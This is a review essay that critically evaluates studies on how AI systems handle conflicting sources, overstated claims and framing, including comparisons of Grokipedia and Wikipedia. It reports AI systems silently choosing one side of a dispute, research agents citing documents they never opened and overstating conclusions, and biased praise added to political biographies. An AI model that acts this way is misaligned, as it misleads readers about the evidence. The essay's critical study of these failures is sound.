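A system can retrieve two sources that contradict each other and still write a text that omits the disagreement. Some disagreement is lost earlier, when sources are selected. Reddit Answers, for example, rarely picks disputed comments. Consolidation determines what happens to the rest, and this matters most on contentious subjects, because Grok rewrote disputed Wikipedia pages more often than less disputed ones.

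### Four outcomes

Suppose a system reads two accounts of a battle. Account A puts the dead at 15,000 and account B puts them at 1,500. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate the problem. The system can do one of four things.

| Outcome | Example | Support in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Report and attribute both positions | "Account A puts the dead at 15,000 and account B at 1,500." | Both |
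| Choose one silently | "The battle killed 15,000 people." | Account A |
| Write something vague in the middle | "The battle caused heavy losses." | Both |
| Correctly reject the weak claim | "The battle killed about 1,500 people. The figure of 15,000 comes from a victory song written a century later." | Account B, and a source on the song |

All four would pass an accuracy audit that accepts a statement if any source supports it. But the second and third hide the dispute.

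The system could also average the two figures and write that 8,250 people died. This misrepresents both sources, because the number is 5.5 times account B's figure and little more than half of account A's. If account A counted the dead of a whole campaign and account B those of a single night, both could be right and the average would be the death toll of neither. Averaging also hides the tenfold gap between the estimates, which is probably the most useful thing for a reader to know about them. An accuracy audit would at least catch this error.

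A simple score for how well a text keeps disagreement is:

conflict preservation = source disagreements reported with attribution ÷ all source disagreements

If the accounts disagree only about the death toll, the first text in the table scores 1 and the others score 0, as does a text that gives the average. If the accounts also disagree about who won, who attacked first and whether the commander was wounded, there are four disagreements. A text that attributes both versions of the death toll and of the winner, but gives only one version of the other two points without mentioning the disagreement, scores 2/4, or 0.5.

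The score is flawed because it gives a text no credit for correctly rejecting a weak claim. It also depends on selection. A system that retrieved only account A has no disagreement to preserve, so an auditor should check which sources it retrieved before giving it any credit.

Disagreement over a battle's death toll is a conflict of fact, which better evidence could settle, at least in principle. Whether the battle was a heroic defence or a treacherous ambush is a conflict of interpretation, and it can continue even after everyone agrees on what happened. An editor can reasonably try to resolve conflicts of fact, but usually has to attribute conflicting interpretations to their sources.

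Some sources only appear to conflict. A search for when Toyota "first came" returns snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that these refer to different events in the company's history. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) addresses this with a grading prompt that tells the judge to count only real contradictions on a core point and to ignore compatible facts and differences in detail or phrasing. Without a rule like this, a scorer would penalise a text for failing to report disputes that don't exist.

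### How do models handle conflicting search results?

The Toyota example comes from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 458 questions, each with about nine Google results on average. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question, discussed their differences and passed the result to a third. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary answers for 115, conflicting opinions or research findings for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for only five.

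A model should describe both sides of a conflict of opinion, combine complementary answers without presenting them as a debate, prefer the latest figure when other sources are out of date, and ignore false information. The benchmark therefore gives credit for correctly rejecting information, which the simple score above does not.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode wrote answers in which the search results supported, on average, 96.2 percent of the factual sentences. It responded appropriately to 74.2 percent of the questions with outdated or false sources, but to only 36.2 percent of those with conflicting opinions. In the failures the researchers read, it gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one.

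This comes close to the joint test that Hadad and colleagues did not run. The 96.2 percent average covers all 458 questions, so support may have been lower on the 115 with conflicting opinions. But even if every unsupported sentence appeared in the answers to those 115, their average would still be about 85 percent. So the sources supported most of what these answers contained, even though most of the answers mishandled the dispute.

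When the model first had to identify the type of conflict, its score on conflicting opinions rose sharply to 73.3 percent, and it reached 87.9 percent when the researchers told it the correct type. But on questions with no conflict, this extra step lowered its score from 78.4 to 74.7 percent. Models also made the opposite mistake of expressing doubt or listing several answers when only one was good. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these results don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary searches. The models are also more than a year old.

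In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. They gave the models conflicting documents on 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Their method works like an accuracy audit, except that it compares each claim with each document separately. One measure is the share of a report's claims that at least one document supports and at least one other contradicts, so a lower score is better. The average share was between 50 and 56 percent.

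Telling the models to hedge, attribute information and point out conflicts hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell from 51.3 to 50.2 percent, and Qwen3's rose from 53.9 to 55.8 percent.

The measure may partly explain this result. A report might say, "Account A puts the dead at 15,000 and account B at 1,500." If the software treats that sentence as one claim, each account supports part of it, which is enough to count as support, so no conflict is recorded. If the software splits it in two, both halves can count as conflicting, and a sentence that preserves the dispute perfectly can get the worst possible score. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed instructions seemed to achieve so little. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that the reports hid disagreement.

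Models can also give too much weight to a bad source. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test in which research agents could find the correct answer in low-level records. The experimenters added one ordinary-looking document that stated a different answer outright, and the agents did not consistently check it against the records. The agent should resolve a factual conflict like this one, so presenting both answers as equally credible would also be a failure.

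### Can a prompt preserve conflicting histories?

Wikipedia's language editions can describe the same event quite differently. Creanga and colleagues studied three events in Romanian history: the Battle of Posada between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottomans at Târgoviște in 1462, and the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940.

For Posada, the researchers collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each one as supporting the Romanian narrative, supporting the Hungarian narrative, neutral or contested. Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 to 0.85 across languages (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the researchers acknowledge that the annotators, who were native speakers, may share the national biases the study was meant to measure.

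In the Romanian article, 91 percent of the citations supported the Romanian narrative and 2 percent the Hungarian one. The Hungarian article was balanced, at 23 and 25 percent. In the English article, 32 percent supported the Romanian narrative and none the Hungarian one. Only two of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition, partly because editors tend to cite books in their own language. An AI system that read only the Romanian article would find little disagreement to preserve, however carefully it wrote.

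For the other two events, the researchers had a model score 29 versions of the articles from 2005 to 2024, with 100 being the most pro-Romanian. The Romanian article on the night attack peaked at 85 in 2020 and fell to 72 in 2024. The Turkish one fell from 70 to 65 and put much more emphasis on Vlad's cruelty. The Russian article on Bessarabia jumped to 72 in 2024, which the researchers tentatively link to changed attitudes among Russian editors after the invasion of Ukraine. These scores are hard to interpret because they are partly based on the model's confidence in its label. An article with a slight but obvious pro-Romanian bias could score higher than one with a strong but unclear bias.

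The researchers then tested whether a model could write a neutral account of the night attack. They extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles, used a model to match conflicting claims, and tried four prompts. Another model instance scored the results from 0 to 1.

When simply asked to summarise the sources, the model scored 0.47 for neutrality and 0.60 for conflict preservation, because it often chose one side's version, for example on whether the attack succeeded. Three more specific prompts all scored 1.00 for conflict preservation. For neutrality, a request for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides scored 0.95, and a request to write as a peer-reviewed historian scored 0.97. An "adversarial" prompt to preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and not resolve the dispute scored 1.00 for neutrality and also did best on source attribution.

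The perfect neutrality score is less impressive than it sounds because the adversarial prompt came close to stating the scoring criteria. Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that accurately represents the conflict and attributes the claims without endorsing either side. The test also covered only one event, and the paper doesn't report which model wrote the summaries or how many were written. The small differences among the three better prompts are probably not meaningful, but the gap between them and the plain request is large enough to take seriously.

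Prompts made far more difference in Creanga and colleagues' test than in Liu and colleagues'. Besides the problem with split claims, a likely reason is that Creanga and colleagues gave the model pairs of claims that another step had already identified as conflicting. Liu and colleagues' models had to detect the conflicts themselves while writing about a broad subject. Cattan and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since their model improved most when someone else had identified the type of conflict.

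### Is it better to settle disagreement before writing?

Most systems give a model all the sources, and the model handles disagreements as it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that determines how to handle disagreements before the writing starts and uses the model only for the wording.

The film reviews came from the website Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff write a short summary of the critics' opinions for many films. The test set had 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each, mostly excerpts of about 21 words. A Gemini model classified critics as openly disagreeing on at least one aspect of about 40 percent of the films in the dataset.

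The method, called belief merging, has three steps:

1. A Qwen model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
2. Software considers every possible combination of seven good-or-bad verdicts and picks the one that disagrees least with the critics in total.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

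The researchers compared this mainly with Fusion-of-N, in which the model receives all the reviews and combines them itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on five criteria. The most relevant criterion, contrast preservation, is meant to measure whether a summary expresses disagreement among the reviewers.

| Model | Model combines the reviews itself | Software merges the opinions first |
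|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

A third method, in which the model answers questions about the reviews before it summarises them, scored between 1.95 and 2.78 with the four smaller models.

Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that merging opinions first makes the results more stable across models. This is true of the Llama models, although part of their improvement has little to do with disagreement. Both Llama models responded to the unmerged reviews of the film *The Words* with programming code or instructions instead of a summary. The Qwen models hardly changed, and GPT-5, by far the most capable model tested, got worse.

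A more basic problem is that the researchers present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but the version they used amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. Nothing in the procedure links one aspect to another, so the software in effect settles each one separately. Suppose 60 critics liked the plot and 34 disliked it. The verdict "good plot" contradicts 34 critics and "bad plot" contradicts 60, so the software picks "good plot". It would pick the same verdict if all 94 had liked the plot, and only an exact tie would produce a mixed one. (If the critics' scores can fall between 0 and 1, it picks "good" when their average is above one half.)

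The model that writes the summary therefore receives a sentence such as "The movie plot is engaging and well developed", with no indication that a third of the critics disliked the plot.

Surprisingly, these summaries still scored above 6 for contrast with most models. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between parts of a film, even when a summary didn't show critics disagreeing. For example, the Llama 3B summary of *The Words* praises the performances and visuals but criticises the plot, script and pacing. A reader would still assume that the critics agreed about each part. The researchers also inspected the summaries of 50 films and found that merging improved them, but they had picked films for which GPT-4.1's scores differed clearly.

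One advantage of settling disagreements before writing is that people can inspect the decision. They could look up the 60–34 split among critics and object to the verdict, which is impossible when a model settles the disagreement as it writes. The method would preserve more disagreement if it gave the writing model the count ("60 of 94 critics liked the plot") instead of the verdict.

### Lost conditions and qualifications

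A summary can also erase disagreement by dropping the conditions attached to a claim. If one trial found that a drug helped teenagers for six months and another found that it did nothing for older adults, the findings are compatible. But if the summary shortens the first finding to "the drug works", it either contradicts the second trial or makes that trial look unnecessary.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They tested how often the summaries turned a finding about specific people into a general statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One original text reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks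 in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

By these criteria, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. With a simple prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most of the models drew broad conclusions more often when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies. DeepSeek's number rose to 87, while Claude's fell to 24. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors.

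The criteria are strict, however. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" counts as overgeneralisation. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, with every prompt. Many of these summaries also broadened the claim in other ways, but few readers would feel misled by the change of tense alone. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements are sometimes justified and help the public understand what results mean for them, but they did not assess whether the evidence justified each one.

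Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested much newer systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* and judged the claims against the evidence. They define smoothing as writing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches them for exceptions, limits and contradictions. A judge then rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where a score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

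The table shows the range across four sets of research questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

One reason is that the models opened few of the documents they cited, 19 percent for Luna and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. They relied mostly on excerpts in the search results, which often leave out the limitations.

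The exact percentages are uncertain. A human annotator rated 73 of the conclusions, and the judge's score was within one point of the annotator's for 93 percent of them, but the annotator confirmed only 62 percent of those the judge had scored 3 or more. An agent that looks hard for exceptions will also find some in almost any long research paper, and someone has to decide which are important enough to mention. The differences between systems are probably too large to depend on these uncertainties.

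The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents and instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect. This may help explain why a simple request for accuracy failed in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. But their models already had the full text, so the wording of the instructions must matter too.

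### The problem of false balance

One objection is that a text shouldn't preserve every dispute. If a thousand historians accept an account and a single blogger rejects it, a summary that attributes both positions gives the blogger far too much importance. Many people also use these tools to get an answer, and a list of who believes what can leave them no better informed than the search results did.

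Wikipedia's due weight rule is the best reply to the first part, because it gives a view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources and doesn't treat disagreement as valuable in itself. The rule also doesn't count documents, which a model might do if told only to reflect its sources.

Liu and colleagues gave models a true-or-false style test, showed them where the documents conflicted with their answers, and asked them to answer again. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then changed its answer because several documents claimed that chewing it is illegal too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable.

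Overall, though, the feedback helped, raising total accuracy by one to four percentage points. The four models corrected 37 to 74 percent of their wrong answers where the documents conflicted, and changed 2 to 4 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Paying attention to conflicts can therefore help a model reach the right conclusion, at least when it has to choose between two given answers.

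Creanga and colleagues address false balance, arguing that preserving a factual conflict doesn't imply that both claims are equally valid, and that future systems will need fact-checking to avoid supporting pseudohistory. This is sensible, but their adversarial prompt doesn't include fact-checking. It tells the model not to resolve the dispute, so the model would presumably give a forged chronicle the same weight as a genuine one.

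A text can give a conclusion to readers who want one and still be honest about the conclusion's limits. Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it answered yes without mentioning people with severe allergies or other medical reasons not to. Adding "apart from people with certain medical conditions" would have made the answer only slightly longer, and either version is much better than "Experts disagree."

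Singha Roy and colleagues also say that their more careful reports kept the central takeaway and dropped only the excessive certainty. Their own example only partly supports this. The question was how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The original report recommended soft protection of important parts of the network over freezing them permanently. The revised report recommends protecting those parts and lists both methods as options. The evidence supports this recommendation better, but readers can no longer learn from it which method to use. None of these studies asked readers whether they would accept a less specific answer in exchange for a better-supported one.

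### How could a score separate justified resolution from erasure?

The simple conflict-preservation score treats every dispute as worth reporting. To fix this, a scorer has to decide for each one whether it is still open or whether the evidence has settled it, and do so before seeing the AI's text. The score then splits into two:

open disputes preserved = open disputes reported with attribution ÷ all open disputes

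settled disputes resolved = settled disputes given the right answer ÷ all settled disputes

Suppose the sources contain ten disagreements, six open and four settled. System A reports all ten as open. System B reports the six open ones and resolves the four settled ones correctly. System C reports two of the open ones, picks a side in the other four without saying so, and presents the four settled ones as open.

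| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 10/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Open disputes preserved | 6/6 | 6/6 | 2/6 |
| Settled disputes resolved | 0/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 |

The simple score ranks System A first and gives System B, which did everything right, the same score as System C, which got most things wrong. Using two separate scores avoids both problems. Averaging them would bring back some of the confusion, because a system that resolved everything and one that resolved nothing could get the same average.

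Deciding which disputes are open is the hard part. A Romanian and a Hungarian historian might well disagree about Posada, so evaluators should have several qualified people label each dispute, and should publish the labelers' reasons and how often they agreed. The labels should depend on the quality, independence and date of the sources, since ten websites that copied the same mistake count as one source.

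Even these scores can miss undue weight. A text that gives one sentence to the majority view and one to a small minority's view would get full marks for reporting the dispute with attribution. The scorer also needs to record how prominent each position is in reliable sources and how much space the text gives it.

A system that picks one side of a dispute without mentioning the other can be right by luck. If its text gives the death toll as 1,500 and the evidence supports that figure, the text is correct, but a reader who has seen 15,000 elsewhere can't tell whether the system considered the higher figure or never found it. When the rejected claim is well known, the scorer should record separately whether the text mentions it and gives a reason for rejecting it.

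## How can changes in praise, blame and emphasis on conflict be measured?

A text can report every open dispute, attribute every position and still favour one side through its wording or the order of its facts. Communication researchers call this framing, and the best-known definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves praise or blame, or what people should do about it.

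Entman gives the example of American news during the Cold War, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not do all four, and many sentences in a text do none of them. Entman's definition of framing is broader than evaluative framing because it includes selection. He argues that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

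Entman also describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers wrote that one programme would save 200 of them, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they wrote instead that 400 would die under the same programme, 22 percent preferred it. Both descriptions are true, so an accuracy audit would pass either one.

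The most prominent part of an encyclopedia article is its lead section, the introduction before the first heading. Hadad and colleagues cite research finding that the lead is the first part Wikipedia's readers see and often the only part they read. If an editor moved a politician's fraud conviction from the lead to the fortieth paragraph, the article would still contain every fact, but many readers would never see the conviction.

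### Scoring the lead section

Hadad and colleagues scored the leads of the same articles in both encyclopedias. Software split each lead into sentences, and gemma3:4b, a small open model from Google, read each sentence on its own and answered two yes-or-no questions. Does the sentence praise, admire or glorify something or someone? Does it focus on disputes, disagreements or controversies, rather than merely mention them? The prompt told the model to ignore factual accuracy. The scores are then:

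praise score = sentences that praise ÷ all sentences in the lead

conflict score = sentences that focus on conflict ÷ all sentences in the lead

If two of a lead's eight sentences praise the subject and four focus on controversies, the lead would score 0.25 for praise and 0.5 for conflict. The researchers left out 21 pages because a lead had fewer than 500 characters.

They then compared the encyclopedias using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same pages. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

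| Subject | Pages | Correlation for praise | Correlation for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 170 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Geopolitics | 145 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Conspiracy theories | 59 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Hadad and colleagues interpret these figures as substantial overall similarity. But a rank correlation can't detect a change that affects every page equally. If three senators' leads scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for praise on Wikipedia and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on Grokipedia, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though every Grokipedia lead was much more flattering. The average difference between the encyclopedias would show such a change, but the main results include only the correlations and a set of outliers.

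Random labelling mistakes lower the correlations, so some of the apparent disagreement in US politics may come from gemma3:4b's mistakes. Pages that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia raise the correlations, and the study did not score copied and rewritten pages separately.

The outliers are mostly in US politics. Grokipedia's lead sections contained more praise and less emphasis on conflict than Wikipedia's for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Among the conspiracy pages, the leads on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones also contained more praise.

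In their introduction, Hadad and colleagues write that generated text has "more conflict-oriented and moralized framing", which is the opposite of what they found for the US political outliers. Neither of their two questions was about morality. The abstract and conclusion refer to localized shifts, which matches the results better. Vlahos and colleagues later summarised the finding as though it applied to the US politics articles in general, but Hadad and colleagues report it only for the outliers.

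### What the lead scores miss

Hadad and colleagues chose gemma3:4b "upon visual inspection" of the output from several models. Its scores correlated moderately to highly with the other models' scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but models can share the same mistakes. The researchers do not report a comparison with human labels, so it is unclear how often a person would agree with the model that a sentence praises someone.

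The scores also depend on how much else is in the lead. Suppose five of the ten sentences in a Wikipedia lead focus on controversies, for a score of 0.5. If Grokipedia kept all five and added ten neutral sentences about the person's education and career, its score would be 0.25. That arguably changes the emphasis, but it doesn't remove or soften any criticism. Counting the controversies in each lead would distinguish this case from one where Grokipedia dropped half of them.

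Entman warns against adding up positive and negative statements as if they were all equally salient. The lead scores do this by giving a sentence about a fraud conviction the same weight as one about a parking dispute, and the first sentence the same weight as the last.

It is also hard to separate praise from flattering facts. "She won two Pulitzer Prizes" is a fact, while "she is a legendary reporter" is what Wikipedia's editors call "puffery". Triedman and Mantzarlis suggested that researchers look for puffery in Grokipedia. A model could reasonably label both sentences about the reporter as praise. The classifier that Koch and Posztos used has a similar weakness with descriptions of politicians' positions.

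The questions about praise and conflict don't cover blame. "Officers failed to hold the building" and "a crowd overran the officers" blame different people, but a model could easily answer no for praise and yes for conflict on both. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to ask whom each sentence blames.

### Do other judges agree about Grokipedia?

Vlahos and colleagues asked four stronger models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) to rate how whole articles on 1,394 politicians portrayed their subjects, on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The prompt defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed this definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings were identical.

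The models' ratings differed widely on how common bias is. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral and Claude only 25 percent, so anyone using just one model could have reported that political biographies are nearly always fair or that they are usually biased. But all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Overall, 39 percent of the ratings of Grokipedia articles were not neutral, compared with 29.7 percent for Wikipedia, and most of the non-neutral ratings were favourable to the politician. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from socially liberal ones.

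This result, which covers a later version of Grokipedia and politicians from many countries, broadly agrees with the praise that Hadad and colleagues found for some Republicans. The comparison between encyclopedias is more trustworthy than either percentage, because a judge that is too strict is probably too strict with both. The comparison could still be wrong if the judges share a bias toward one encyclopedia. All four models have presumably trained on a lot of Wikipedia, and they may rate its style as neutral partly because it is familiar. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones.

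### Who does what to whom?

Hadad and colleagues also measured framing with software that converts sentences into abstract meaning representation, a format that records who does what to whom and ignores most differences in wording. This measure covered the full text of the articles and did not involve asking a model for its opinion of a sentence. "Kelly credited Trump" and "Trump was credited by Kelly" should both produce a relation with Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, as the agent and Donald Trump as the target.

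A list of verb meanings then determines whether each relation is supportive, conflictive or neutral. Crediting someone is supportive. The researchers combined the relations from all the articles on a subject into a network for each encyclopedia, with people, organisations and countries as its points and the relations as arrows between them. For each actor they calculated:

sentiment balance = (supportive − conflictive) ÷ (supportive + conflictive)

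The balance runs from −1, where every non-neutral relation is conflictive, to +1, where every non-neutral relation is supportive. Suppose Wikipedia's articles contain six supportive and two conflictive relations directed at a senator. The balance is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.5. If Grokipedia's articles contain five supportive and three conflictive ones, the balance is 0.25, so their portrayal of the senator is somewhat less favorable. The researchers calculated separate balances for how others treat an actor and how the actor treats others.

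More than 75 percent of the actors that Hadad and colleagues compared had nearly the same balances in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Only a few, such as Marco Rubio and the commentator Candace Owens, differed more, usually either in how others treated them or in how they treated others, but not both. Most relations in both networks were neutral. Two actors were rarely hostile to each other, and conflicts rarely formed a loop in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Hadad and colleagues conclude that Grokipedia largely preserved Wikipedia's narrative structure.

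### Does the narrative really stay the same?

The method excludes some changes that would count against this conclusion. The researchers kept only entities that appeared in both encyclopedias and that the software had assigned to the same category, such as person or organisation. This makes the networks easier to compare and removes some errors, but the comparison misses any actor whom Grokipedia added or left out entirely.

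Suppose Wikipedia's articles include a whistleblower who accuses the senator in six sentences, and Grokipedia's articles never mention her. The filter would delete her and her six accusations from Wikipedia's network. The table shows the effect if the remaining relations are identical.

| Relations directed at the senator | Wikipedia, whistleblower included | Wikipedia, after the filter | Grokipedia |
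|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conflictive | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment balance | −0.14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The method would show no change, even though Grokipedia had dropped the senator's main accuser. If even one Grokipedia article on another subject mentioned the accuser, she would stay in both networks and the method would detect the missing accusations.

A second filter may also hide large changes. The researchers ranked actors by their number of supportive and conflictive relations within each encyclopedia, kept the top tenth and compared the actors that remained in both. This excludes actors whose balance of support and conflict depends on one or two sentences. But an actor with 40 such relations in Wikipedia and three in Grokipedia would probably miss Grokipedia's top tenth and drop out of the comparison. The 75 percent figure therefore describes only actors with many such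 relations in both encyclopedias, whose portrayal is probably the least likely to change.

The software also discarded pronouns. Biographies call their subjects "he" or "she" in many sentences, so a sentence such as "He accused the governor of lying" would contribute nothing. The software would also miss an adjective such as "disgraced" if the verb stayed the same.

The balance also does not depend on the total number of relations. It is 0.5 for 60 supportive and 20 conflictive relations, and also for six and two, so Grokipedia could cut nine-tenths of both kinds without changing it.

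The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the most discussed actors appearing in both encyclopedias mostly kept a similar mix of support and conflict. This is still informative, because a wholesale reversal of heroes and villains would probably have shown up. To test the broader claim, the researchers could rerun the analysis with all actors or report how many relations the filters removed from each encyclopedia.

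### Comparing a summary with its source

A change in framing is easier to study when a model summarises one known text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers calculated:

framing-change rate = summaries with a different label from their source ÷ all summaries

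The average rate was 26.42 percent. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the models were mostly small open ones, plus OpenAI's old GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models may therefore do better.

An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), shows the direction of the changes for four models. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative affected less than 1 percent of the news summaries and between 1.6 and 4.0 percent of the review summaries. Review summaries most often changed from positive to neutral, while interview summaries changed from negative to neutral somewhat more often than the reverse.

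The judge's mistakes may account for many of the apparent changes. The researchers tested the judge on 500 Amazon reviews, and its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on reviews and their summaries, it would label the two differently about 15 percent of the time (1 − 0.92 × 0.92) even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the four models had measured rates of change between 14.5 and 16.0 percent on reviews. Mistakes probably produce fewer false changes than this estimate, because a judge that misreads an ambiguous review may misread its summary in the same way, and because some reviewers give four stars to a lukewarm review. Still, the test gives little reason to trust small differences, and it did not cover interviews or summaries.

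The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, in which a customer praised a Samsung tablet, complained about its storage and ended by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentioned the praise, the complaints and the return, and "negative" seems a fair label for a review by someone who returned the product.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied 15,499 summaries that 27 mostly older systems wrote of BBC articles. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the story through a particular interpretation instead of just conveying the main event. Experts checked and corrected the models' judgments. For one article, the human-written summary stated that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a system's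 summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The agreement with the models' majority vote was moderate to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.616. When the models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8 percent of the time. When the models voted "not framed", the experts considered the summary framed 16.3 percent of the time. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals:

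estimated framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the models' vote classifies 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected estimate is 0.778 × 0.6 + 0.163 × 0.4, about 53 percent. The correction assumes that the models make the same mistakes on every system and subject. If they recognised framing better in fluent text than in clumsy text, the correction would not remove that bias.

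By this measure, about 53 percent of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, compared with 31 percent of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did in political news. Smaller models often fell below them, perhaps because their summaries were too poor to express a clear interpretation. Length may also explain part of the difference, since framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed texts 83, and a longer text has more chances to include a loaded phrase.

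This method compares the model's text with what a person wrote about the same article. It can show that a model frames stories more often than a journalist does, but without a comparison to the article itself, it can't show whether the model added the framing or kept it from the article.

In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) asked crowd workers to read a news article, highlight the passages they considered morally framed, and then rate from 1 to 5 how well each of five summaries preserved those passages. Two workers assessed each of the 60 articles, and eight media and communication experts assessed 24 of them.

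Readers gave summaries produced by an ordinary request an average score of 3.15. When the researchers also gave the model, Llama 3 70B, a list of the article's morally charged words and asked it to keep as many as possible, the score rose to 3.33. The number of these words in a typical summary rose by 71 percent, from 5.9 to 10.0, so counting words alone would have overstated the small improvement that readers noticed. The evaluations also showed a risk that the model would add moral language to neutral parts of an article.

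*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, applied a similar test to chatbots. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One criterion was "editorialization", in which an assistant adds words that imply an opinion or value judgement and are not in the cited source. Serious problems were most common with sourcing (31 percent of answers), accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent), and less common with editorialization. The definition covers only additions, so an assistant that dropped all the criticism from an article would not count as editorializing.

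### Is a change of tone a fault?

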